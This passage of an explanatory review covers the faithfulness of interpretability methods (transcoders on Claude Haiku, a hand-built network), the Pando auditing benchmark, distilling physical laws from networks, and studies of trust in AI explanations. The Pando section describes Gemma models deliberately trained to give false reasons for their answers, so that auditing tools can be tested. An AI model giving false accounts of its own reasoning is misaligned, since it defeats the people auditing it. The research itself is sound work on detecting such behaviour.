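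Ameisen and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 in Haiku. According to the graph, one set of features combines the final digits, 6 and 9, to get a number ending in 5. Another set estimates the total at around 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the activity of the features for the final 6, the features for the rough total hardly changed, and Haiku answered 98, which ends in 8, the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final 9 should have given a number ending in 2, the final digit of 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. The graph therefore seems correct in showing separate paths for the final digit and the rough total, but it doesn't fully predict what happens when someone interferes with one of them.

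The tests were also somewhat easy to pass. The researchers usually changed several features at once and checked only whether the effects went in the right direction. They tried each change over different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They also kept attention fixed, so the tests could miss effects that the graph had left out.

Broader tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same small change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the differences grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects, and were greater for larger transcoders.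 So although a transcoder with more features matches the original model's normal behaviour better, it may be a worse guide to what happens when someone changes the original.

### When a transcoder skips a step

In a large model nobody knows the true mechanism, so a wrong explanation is hard to recognise. A study by researchers in a mentoring programme, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, used a tiny network with weights they had set by hand. It has four inputs, *a* to *d*, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and calculates whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. The first layer has four neurons:

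*e = max(0, a − b − 1), f = max(0, b − a − 1)*

*g = max(0, c − d − 1), h = max(0, d − c − 1)*

The second layer combines them:

*i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)*

If *a* is true and *b* is false, *e* is 1. If *d* is true and *c* is false, *h* is 1. If both hold, the sum is 2, so *i* is 1, which means "true". If either pair is equal, the sum is at most 1 and *i* is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly but had no active features in the second layer. Four features in the first layer each detected one of the four true combinations and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder therefore represents the answer as computed from the inputs without *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, but the real network loses the answer if those four values are erased before the second layer reads them. Ordinary transcoders, trained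 to write only to their own layer, kept both steps.

A reader of the study suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. If *a* is 3, *b* is −1, and *c* and *d* are both 1, then *e* is 3 and *i* is 2. The network gives a positive answer even though *c* and *d* are equal. The two-step account predicts this mistake, but a list of the four true combinations does not.

The penalty in the training formula helps explain the shortcut. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of nine layers has a ‖*W*‖ of √9, or 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer have a total of 9. Once an early feature is active, having it write later results as well therefore adds less to the penalty than using separate features would.

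Real language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model predicts the word "sell" in a software licence. The cross-layer version suggested that the model had memorised the text. The ordinary version also had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 others. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model predicted "selling" instead. Results were similar with an invented licence.

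The researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain which account is correct without knowing the true mechanism. The cross-layer version could be right about the memorised text, and shortcuts may be harder to learn in a large model than in a network with 16 possible inputs. The researchers propose penalising a feature separately for each layer it writes to, but a commenter who tried something similar on another model saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

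Ordinary transcoders have drawbacks too. In the example where Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61 per cent of the influence on the output back to the prompt, they could trace only 37 per cent with ordinary transcoders. An analyst may have to choose between a more complete account and one that is less likely to skip steps.

### From small networks to large ones

The hand-built network proves that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step. It can't show how often this happens in a language model, so the researchers needed evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma. The same limit applies whenever someone studies a small, readable network to understand a large one.

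Similar performance is a weak reason to assume a similar mechanism. *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformer* compares a one-layer and a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of letters. Their losses on ordinary test data were 1.24 and 1.40. On sequences unlike the training data, the one-layer model had a loss of 0.73 in one comparison and the two-layer model had 6.42. Someone who worked out the smaller model's method and assumed the larger one shared it would have been wrong, even though the models differed by only one layer. Both are toy models, so this result doesn't show how often the assumption fails for real ones.

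A transparent network and an ordinary one are more likely to work by the same mechanism if they share an architecture and training data. Gao and colleagues find it plausible that transformers of all sizes learn the same basic circuits. As preliminary evidence, they report that largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict. This evidence is weak, because almost any method would have trouble predicting a rare name.

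Predicting an unexpected failure is better evidence. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to predict a weakness on long lists, and dense models had it too. But those models were about as capable as the sparse one, so the result supports generalizing from sparse to dense models more than from small to large ones. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues found features for final digits and for rough totals in both their 18-layer model and the much larger Haiku, but they had to examine both models to discover the similarity.

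### Pando: planted rules

Even a faithful account of a model's internals may be unnecessary if people can learn as much by asking the model questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this, using 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained to follow hidden decision trees. In one scenario, the model is given ten facts about a car, such as its brand, price and horsepower, and answers whether to buy it, but the tree uses only one to four of those facts.

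A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their answers, another third learned to give false reasons based on irrelevant facts, and the rest learned no explanations. A language model acting as an investigator received ten cases with the model's answers. Sometimes it also received the output of one interpretability tool, or the reasons the model gave when asked. It then wrote a rule, which a second language model applied to 90 new cases.

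Zhong and colleagues first prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let *D* be the ten cases and answers, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's answer to it. If Acc is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the given information, then

*0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))*

The term *I* measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has everything else. The gain in accuracy can't be negative, because an ideal investigator can ignore the tool. It also has an upper limit. The best guess is always the more likely answer, so accuracy depends on how far the probability of "yes" is from one half. A tool can raise accuracy only by shifting that probability, and a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the average shift in terms of *I*. For example, a tool that adds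 0.02 nats of information (about 0.03 bits) can raise the best accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

The table shows the percentage of new cases that each investigator predicted correctly. The margins of error are about two points either way.

| Information besides the ten cases | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
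| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| None, but a search limited to decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they didn't, the most useful tools were gradients, which measure how much the answer changes when an input changes slightly, and relevance patching, which refines the same idea. Both score each input's importance but don't describe the steps between input and answer. Circuit tracing does describe those steps, but it gave no reliable benefit.

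The last row is for an ordinary program that was given only the form of the rule, a decision tree, and had no access to the model's internals. It did nearly as well as relevance patching when explanations were false. The investigator with no tool had therefore not extracted everything from the ten cases. The theorem is about an ideal investigator, so a gain in the table doesn't prove that a tool supplied new information. The tool may only have helped the language model use what it already had. Real auditors, however, would rarely know what form a hidden rule takes.

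The design may also have put circuit tracing at a disadvantage. The team had to cut the method's output to about 200,000 tokens to fit the investigator's limit. The transcoders came from the original Gemma, before the team trained it on the rules. That training changed only the query and value weights in the attention layers, and query weights help to determine where a model attends, which circuit tracing treats as fixed. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That seems reasonable for tools in general, but less so for circuit tracing if the setting happened to test its main weakness.

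### When imitation becomes explanation

To claim that a readable network explains an ordinary one, a researcher should be able to match a step in the readable network to its counterpart in the original and correctly predict what happens when she removes that counterpart. In the hand-built network, she would erase *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*. The cross-layer transcoder's account implies that the answer would survive, but it would not, so the experiment would refute the account even though the transcoder matches every intermediate value in normal use.

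Removing a step is a better test than setting its value far outside the normal range. An extreme enough value can change the output even if the original doesn't normally use that step, so changing quotation marks through a bridge, or reversing the features for a digit, is only moderate evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the researcher wrote down the expected size of the effect beforehand and also tested a rival explanation that implied a different result. The two accounts of the licence text would suit this test because only one of them has a general step for present-tense verbs.

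The claim should also be no broader than the tests. The experiments on 36 + 59 support the view that Haiku computes the final digit and the rough total separately, at least for that sum. They don't show that the transcoder explains Haiku as a whole, or even all of its arithmetic. For the disguised request for malware, the graph can't yet support any explanation of why Haiku refused, because nearly all the computation on the scrambled words is in the error nodes.

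## Have transparent models explained opaque systems in the sciences?

Scientists usually train a neural network to study something other than the network itself. A physicist who trains one on planetary orbits wants to understand the planets, and a readable explanation of the network helps her do that only if the network models them accurately.

A formula distilled from a network may therefore describe the network, the natural system, both or neither. Suppose a network trained on badly timed recordings predicts that a stone falls 4.7*t*² metres in *t* seconds, when the true figure is about 4.9*t*². A formula with 4.7 describes the network, one with 4.9 describes the stone, and one with 4.8 describes neither exactly. Many networks are trained on simulations, so a formula might also describe the simulation. It has to be checked separately against the network, the simulation and the natural system.

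| What the formula is meant to describe | Check |
|---|---|
| The trained network | Put the formula in place of the part it came from, without refitting it, and compare the outputs, including on unusual inputs |
| The simulation that produced the data | Compare the formula's predictions with simulated cases of a kind absent from training |
| The natural system | Predict measurements under new conditions or after an intervention, and compare the formula's constants with independent measurements |

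### From messages to formulas

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula by combining variables and operations at random, keeping the simplest and most accurate results, and varying them again. The search takes too long when there are many variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by first training a neural network whose parts are small enough to search separately.

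They used a graph network, which treats each particle as a node and connects it to the others. It contains two learned functions:

*message from j to i = F(particle i, particle j)*

*acceleration of i = G(particle i, sum of all messages to i)*

Newtonian mechanics has the same structure. A force acts between each pair of particles, the forces on a particle add up, and their sum divided by its mass gives its acceleration. But a message is only a list of numbers, and training doesn't require it to represent a force.

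Cranmer and colleagues argue that the messages must be the true forces, possibly rotated or stretched, if two conditions hold. The first is that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. *G* must then turn one message into one force and the sum of two messages into the sum of two forces, so it must be linear in the messages. The second is that each message has only as many numbers as a force has components, which makes *G* reversible. With 100 numbers per message, the network has room to represent forces in other ways.

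To test this, they simulated particles under six known force laws and trained several versions of the network. One had 100 numbers per message, another had exactly two or three, and another had 100 with a penalty for using them. The table shows two of the systems. The last column measures how well a linear combination of the true force components fits the main message numbers.

| System | Version of the network | Prediction error | Match with true forces (R²) |
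|---|---|---|---|
| Springs, two dimensions | 100 numbers | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| | Two numbers | 0.046 | 1.000 |
| | 100 numbers with penalty | 0.045 | 1.000 |
| Charges, three dimensions | 100 numbers | 1.2 | 0.013 |
| | Three numbers | 0.99 | 0.980 |
| | 100 numbers with penalty | 0.94 | 0.002 |

The spring networks predicted almost equally well, but only two had messages readable as forces. For charges, the most accurate network's messages had almost no linear relation to the forces. Cranmer and colleagues' own results for charges contradict their statement that the penalised version showed the highest correlations.

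The next step was to record one message number for many pairs of particles and search for a formula that reproduced it. For the springs, the search returned, apart from a tiny constant,

*message ≈ 0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy) / r*

where *Δx* and *Δy* are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles and *r* is the straight-line distance. This is very nearly (0.60*Δx* + 1.36*Δy*)(1 − 1/*r*). It is zero when *r* is 1, the natural length of the springs, and changes sign on either side, as a spring's force does when it switches from pushing to pulling. The numbers 0.60 and 1.36 reflect the direction in which the network happened to measure the force.

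The search produces several formulas of increasing complexity, and the researchers chose the one with the largest fall in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. If two extra units halve the error, the formula scores 0.69/2, or about 0.35. If five more units then reduce the error by 10 per cent, the longer formula scores only 0.02, so the researchers would choose the shorter one.

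Splitting the network makes the search for formulas much smaller. If *F* and *G* each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together would mean checking a billion billion pairs, while searching for each separately would mean checking two billion formulas. But the split depends on knowing in advance that particles interact in pairs and that the effects add up. The researchers also supplied useful variables such as *r*. Even so, the search did not always recover the law, especially when the messages had not become compact.

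### A formula that was better than its network

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. In a simulation of the universe, dark matter collects in clumps called halos. They trained a graph network on 215,854 halos to predict how dense the matter around each one is, compared with the average, from the halo's own properties and those of its neighbours. The distilled formula was

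*density = C₁ + S / (C₂ + C₃M)*

Here *M* is the halo's mass and *S* is a sum over its neighbours that gives more weight to heavier and closer ones. The new formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand. The new formula has seven adjustable constants and the old one has three, so some of the improvement may come from its greater flexibility.

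Another test makes it less likely that flexibility is the whole explanation. The researchers removed the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the procedure on the rest, and got a formula of the same form. On the removed halos, the network's average error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089.

Given the two errors, the formula's predictions on those halos must have differed from the network's by at least 0.053 on average, so the formula can't have been a close copy of the network there. It differed because it described the simulation more accurately. Such a difference was likely, since the researchers refit the formula's constants to the data after extracting it. A study that reported only accuracy on the task, or only fidelity to the network, would have missed this.

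All the halos were simulated, so the formula may not describe the real universe. Cranmer and colleagues find it physically sensible that nearby mass matters most, but they leave the less obvious parts of the formula for later work.

### Rediscovering gravity

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They used 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), which form 465 pairs. They trained the network on 30 years of positions and velocities at half-hour intervals and kept three more years for validation.

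The researchers built in more physics than Cranmer and colleagues had. They required the force of one body on another to be equal and opposite to the force in return, which is Newton's third law. The network divided the total force on each body by a number it learned for that body, which plays the role of mass in Newton's second law. It received only relative positions, so it couldn't learn a law that depended on where the solar system was, and random rotations during training made it less likely to treat any direction as special. Doubling every mass and every force would leave the accelerations unchanged, so the researchers fixed the Sun's mass at 1 and could recover only relative masses.

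The network still had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance. Symbolic regression on 500 of its outputs gave Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. When the researchers used this formula to estimate the masses again, the estimates matched the known values almost perfectly. The formula also predicted orbits far more accurately than the network did, so here too it described the planets better than it described the network.

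The positions that Lemos and colleagues describe as observations came from NASA's Horizons system, which computes them with orbital models that already include gravity. The network was therefore partly recovering a law that NASA had used to generate the data. The study is a good test of the method but weaker evidence that the method could have found the law from telescope readings. Lemos and colleagues also say the formula should work for galaxies, but that claim needs other evidence because the study covers only 31 bodies around one star.

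A 2025 study by Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, comes closer to discovery. It tracked small particles floating in an electrically charged gas. Forces in this system need not be equal and opposite, because the surrounding gas takes part in them. The model had separate parts for drag, forces from the environment and forces between particles. It accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance in the particles' accelerations, and two independent ways of inferring the particles' masses agreed. The learned forces showed that common theoretical assumptions about the particles' charge, and about how far its influence reaches, were substantially wrong. The model learned from a real experiment that other laboratories can repeat, so it passes a stricter check than the rediscovery of gravity.

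Even when a network predicts correctly, its internal variables may not be the ones a physicist would choose. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network that learned about motion under gravity needed two variables, and each was a mixture of distance and speed. Any two different mixtures would predict equally well, because one can always convert them back to distance and speed. Finding a strange variable in a network is therefore not enough to conclude that it has a special role in nature.

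### Improving a readable theory of choice

In psychology, researchers have used an opaque model to find where a readable one was failing. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the opaque model, Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than established cognitive models in almost every experiment.

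One experiment asked people to choose the better of two products using ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. The researchers turned this simple explanation into a formal model and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. The simple model scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.

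They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model did not. In all of these, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a more reliable expert. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new model, which a person can still read, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

Centaur was useful here because a readable model can fail to predict a choice for two reasons: the person may have chosen more or less at random, or the model may leave something out. If another model can predict the choice, the second reason is more likely. But the result explains people's behaviour, not Centaur, which may reach the same predictions differently. The result also comes from a single experiment, and a stronger test would be a new experiment with pairs of products where the number of ratings favours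 one and the reliability of the experts favours the other.

Critics doubt that Centaur is a model of the human mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, when people manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond. Other researchers removed the task instructions and found that Centaur still predicted people's choices in some tasks, which suggests that it had partly learned patterns in the answers. These are serious objections to Centaur as a theory, but they matter less when it is used to find what a theory is missing, because the researchers who used it this way tested their revised model against people's choices, not Centaur's.

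Other researchers search for readable theories directly. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues had a language model write and repeatedly modify short computer programs that predict the next choice in simple learning tasks, and kept those that predicted best. For data from humans, rats and fruit flies, these programs fit behaviour better than the best models scientists had written by hand. A person can read every line of such a program but may still struggle to tell which lines describe the animal and which only improve the program's predictions.

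### Why some combinations of mutations are worse

Diffuse large B-cell lymphoma is an aggressive blood cancer that standard treatment cures in about 60 per cent of patients. Statistical methods can sort patients into genetic groups with different chances of survival, but this grouping largely leaves out how one patient's mutations act together. In *Patient-specific computational models predict prognosis in B cell lymphoma*, Norris, Jones and colleagues (2024) used a mechanistic model to try to work out these combined effects.

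Their model is a set of equations for how the amounts of various molecules in a B cell change over time, with parameters taken from earlier laboratory work on healthy cells. To represent a patient, the researchers changed only the parameters that the patient's mutations affect. They multiplied the relevant parameter by 1.5 for a mutation that increases a gene's activity and by 0.5 for one that reduces it, so two mutations that each raise the same signal gave 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times the normal value. They then simulated 12 hours in the cell's life and checked at six hours whether it was unusually ready to divide, unusually resistant to dying, or both.

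In the first group of 113 patients, 25 per cent had both signs, and half of these had relapsed, worsened or died within 55 months. After ten years, 78 per cent of patients with neither sign and 52 per cent of those with one sign were alive without progression. The researchers repeated the analysis on two other groups, of 354 and 276 patients. Patients with both signs had poor outcomes at 2.6 times the rate of other patients in one group and 7.1 times in the other.

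A much simpler method is to check whether a patient has mutations in both cell-division genes and cell-death genes. But patients with both kinds of mutation did worse in one group, about the same in another and significantly better in the third. One likely reason is that a single change can have opposing effects. An extra copy of part of chromosome 19, for example, increases one protein that promotes cell division and two that promote cell death, so only a calculation can give the net result.

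The model also suggests how some mutations do harm. Extra activity of the gene *MYC* shortened a 12-hour cell cycle by about 8 minutes, less than the researchers had expected. But about 8 per cent of normal simulated cells had stopped dividing, and the extra *MYC* activity restarted over 80 per cent of them. In laboratory measurements, too, *MYC* has little effect on the speed of division and can restart resting cells. A statistical link between *MYC* and survival would not show whether the gene speeds up division or restarts resting cells.

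The model is still an incomplete explanation of the disease. Norris and colleagues assume that cancerous cells otherwise behave like healthy ones and that every mutation has an effect of the same size. They assigned some genes missing from the model to the nearest available substitute. They compared the simulation with a simple check for mutations and with existing clinical measures, but not with a machine-learning model trained on the same mutations, which might have predicted survival as well or better.

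Experiments can test individual mechanisms more directly than survival records can. *Computational modelling of aggressive B-cell lymphoma* (Jayawant, Vareli and colleagues, 2025), a review from the same research group, describes a related model. It predicted that blocking two particular survival proteins together would kill some lymphoma cells more effectively than the effects of blocking each alone would suggest, and laboratory tests confirmed this. But according to the review, no clinical trial has yet shown that choosing treatments with such models gives better results than treating everyone alike.

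In other cases, scientists can add the mechanism after a statistical model has succeeded. Rebner, Mittelstät and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in bioanalytics*, discuss a model that estimates the share of living cells in a culture from the light passing through it. Chemicals absorb some of the light, cells and their fragments scatter some, and both effects change as the culture ages. The model could therefore be tracking the age of the culture or the number of cells. Rebner and colleagues recommend a controlled experiment, and then a method that separates the signal into contributions from living cells, dead cells and the liquid around them. They call this a move towards a grey-box model.

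### When a reliable opaque model is enough

Some scientific tasks may not require an explanation of the opaque system. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that scientists can sometimes trust an opaque method without understanding how it works. Their main case is the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. The array collects data faster than its researchers can analyse it, and machine learning could help them catch up.

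They propose four conditions:

1. The training data covers a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers track the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the method where other methods have already given answers.
4. In new territory, its results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for repeated observations of a familiar object, but the fourth is needed when the method goes beyond what anyone has measured.

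In a search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope, volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a neural network trained on them found 2,487 more candidates. Scientists confirmed 1,701 of these, or about 68 per cent. The network was useful despite its errors because experts could recognise a trail for themselves, and knowing how it worked would have added little.

Astronomers interpret images of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, using simulations that physicists build from the laws of gravity and of hot, magnetised gas. An engineer might call these white-box models. None of them matches all 11 facts that astronomers have established about the object. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test in longer runs. The fault could lie in the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements, and the simulations are too complex for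 anyone to trace the failure to a particular assumption. Doboszewski and Elder argue that in this case scientists do need to understand the simulations' inner workings.

This opacity can also affect readable methods. The imaging algorithm PRIMO uses a technique that researchers don't generally consider opaque, but it learned what black holes look like from 30,720 snapshots of such simulations. It can produce sharper images than the telescopes alone allow, but the extra detail depends on the simulations being right. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on that detail, because no independent method can check it.

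Their argument is convincing for classification and measurement, where scientists want an answer and have another way to check it. It offers less to someone who wants to know why something happens. In one example they cite, a network estimated the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10 per cent from the properties of a single galaxy. It then failed on galaxies from a different simulation, and nobody could easily tell what it had learned. Training on more diverse simulations might have made the network reliable on both, but cosmologists still would not have learned from it how a galaxy reflects the density of the universe around it.

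They also point out that astronomy has low social stakes. Its networks classify objects such as asteroids, whereas a court's decision affects a defendant, who may have a right to the reasons for it even when the score behind it is reliable.

### Where the method carries over

The clearest successes come from physics, where a few variables determine each interaction, scientists know roughly what form the law should take, and they can check the result by experiment or against independent measurements. Explaining how people choose between two products is a similar problem, since the choice involves only a handful of ratings and psychologists can repeat the experiment.

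The lymphoma model has many more variables. Its connections came from decades of laboratory work on which molecules affect which others, so the researchers did not have to infer them from 113 patients. Detailed knowledge of a mechanism can therefore take the place of simplicity, but somebody has to collect it first. The ecological automata of Kalmykov and Kalmykov were simple but lacked field data.

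Researchers in different fields can use the same procedure. They can give a network a structure that matches the problem, extract a readable model from it, and test that model on new cases. But the structure has to come from knowledge of the field. A graph network that adds up forces between pairs of objects suits planets, but it could mislead an ecologist if the effect of one species on another depends on a third.

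A poor choice of structure may also be hard to notice. Because Cranmer and colleagues already knew the true forces, they could tell that the messages in their most accurate network for charged particles were unreadable. In a field with no known law, a researcher would see only accurate predictions and a search that returned no convincing formula. She couldn't tell from these whether the system had no simple law or the network had represented the law in a form the search couldn't recover.

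## Does understanding a model increase trust in it?

A physicist who distils a formula from a network can check it against new measurements before relying on it, but a doctor or shop manager who receives a model's recommendation usually has to decide quickly whether to follow it. Advocates of transparency often assume that transparent models are easier to understand, that people trust what they understand, and that they use what they trust.

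A version of this chain guided a large research programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme aimed to help people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha write that an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, and researchers can test how accurate that model is. The mental model and the system's recommendations then help or harm the user's performance, and the process leads to "appropriate, or inappropriate, trust". DARPA's version is more careful than the simple chain because it allows for explanations that make people trust a system wrongly.

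The apartment experiments showed that people may not understand a model even when they can see all of it. If they do understand it, they may still not trust it, and if they trust it, they may still not use it. Using it more also might not do any good.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trusting a model as believing that it will keep to some "contract" and accepting the risk that it won't. The contract is whatever the person expects of the model, such as predicting accurately or not discriminating by race. A loan officer who uses a credit score takes a risk, because a borrower with a good score may default. If nothing bad can happen, there is no trust to measure. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experiments which ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measure neither trust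 nor trustworthiness.

Reliance is a behaviour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review, gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by delegating a prediction to it and accepting the result. Trust and reliance don't always occur together. A nurse whose hospital requires her to follow a risk score relies on it whether or not she trusts it. A specialist may trust a score but seldom rely on it because she rarely needs it.

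A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. The review credits John Lee and Katrina See, who wrote about automation in general in 2004, among others, with the idea that people should match their trust to what a system can do. People misuse a system when they trust it too much, and leave a good one unused when they trust it too little.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust can match a model's quality by luck. They call trust warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose doctors trust a diagnostic tool because its screens look professional. The tool may well be accurate, since a company with a large budget can pay for both good design and good engineering. But if a software update made the predictions worse and didn't change the screens, the doctors would trust the tool as much as before.

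Researchers can test whether people's trust in a model depends on its accuracy by measuring that trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring again. If people accept 90 per cent of the model's advice both when it is right 80 per cent of the time and when it is right 60 per cent of the time, they are not responding to its accuracy.

### More acceptance without better judgement

Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without an explanation, people accept 80 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so they accept 64 right and 16 wrong. An explanation raises both rates to 90 per cent, so they accept 72 right and 18 wrong.

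Trust has risen, at least as measured by how often people accept advice. But they still accept good and bad advice at the same rate, so they are no better at telling the two apart.

They still make better decisions. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so the number of right decisions is the number of times people accept right advice plus the number of times they reject wrong advice. The table compares this explanation with one that helps people spot the model's errors.

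| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Explanation that makes all advice more convincing | 72 | 18 | 74 |
| Explanation that helps people spot errors | 72 | 8 | 84 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The merely convincing explanation raises the number of right decisions from 68 to 74 because people accept more of the advice and most of it is right. If only 50 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same increase in acceptance would leave the number of right decisions at 50. An experiment in which explanations improve people's decisions may therefore show only that the model was better than the people. The third row is the only one in which people do better than the model alone, and the only one in which they show any appropriate reliance.

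### Does explainability go with trust?

In the largest attempt to pool the evidence on trust, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. It found an average correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22).

This correlation is weak. Its square is 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results also varied between studies, and Atf and Lewis attribute about 78 per cent of that variation to real differences rather than chance. Given the spread they report, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, so a hospital can't infer much from the average about what its own doctors will do.

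Atf and Lewis report slightly different figures for the same result in different places, and call the correlation "moderate" in one passage and "weak" in another. It is weak by their own scale. A correlation also can't show that explanations cause trust. Only 25 of the 90 studies used inherently transparent models, and the rest mostly concern explanations of opaque ones.

Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, which record what people say and not what they do. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why is it so hard for AI to win user trust* describes experiments that used a behavioural measure, the weight of advice:

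*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)*

In these experiments, making the AI interpretable had no significant effect on trust, measured by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. A person who ignores the AI scores 0 and one who adopts its estimate scores 1. Someone who first puts the chance of an event at 25 per cent, sees the AI put it at 50, and then answers 75 scores 2, which is more trust than the advice could justify.

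### Do explanations help people and AI work together?

Even a strong effect on trust would not show that people made better decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines performance instead, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of these combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

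Vaccaro and colleagues report results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

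Who was better at the task mattered much more. One experiment used the same design to study photographs of birds and fake hotel reviews.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people did better with the AI than without it, but would have done better still by accepting everything it said. People and the AI together did better on the birds than either did alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation would have to help people who lack that judgement decide when to overrule it, and on average the explanations in these experiments apparently didn't.

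That average may depend on whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included experiments with such feedback. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session with no practice, and never found out when the AI had been wrong.

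When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, it did better (*g* = 0.30), although the interval of −0.18 to 0.48 includes zero. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference.

This makes sense if people need experience to interpret an explanation. A radiologist who sees that a model has highlighted the edge of an X-ray can't tell from one case whether this is a bad sign. After fifty cases with known outcomes, she might notice that the model is usually wrong when it highlights the edge. But the estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, and none of the studies compared participants who got feedback with participants who didn't. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, for instance by using easier tasks. Berger and colleagues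 therefore call for experiments that give feedback to only some participants.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

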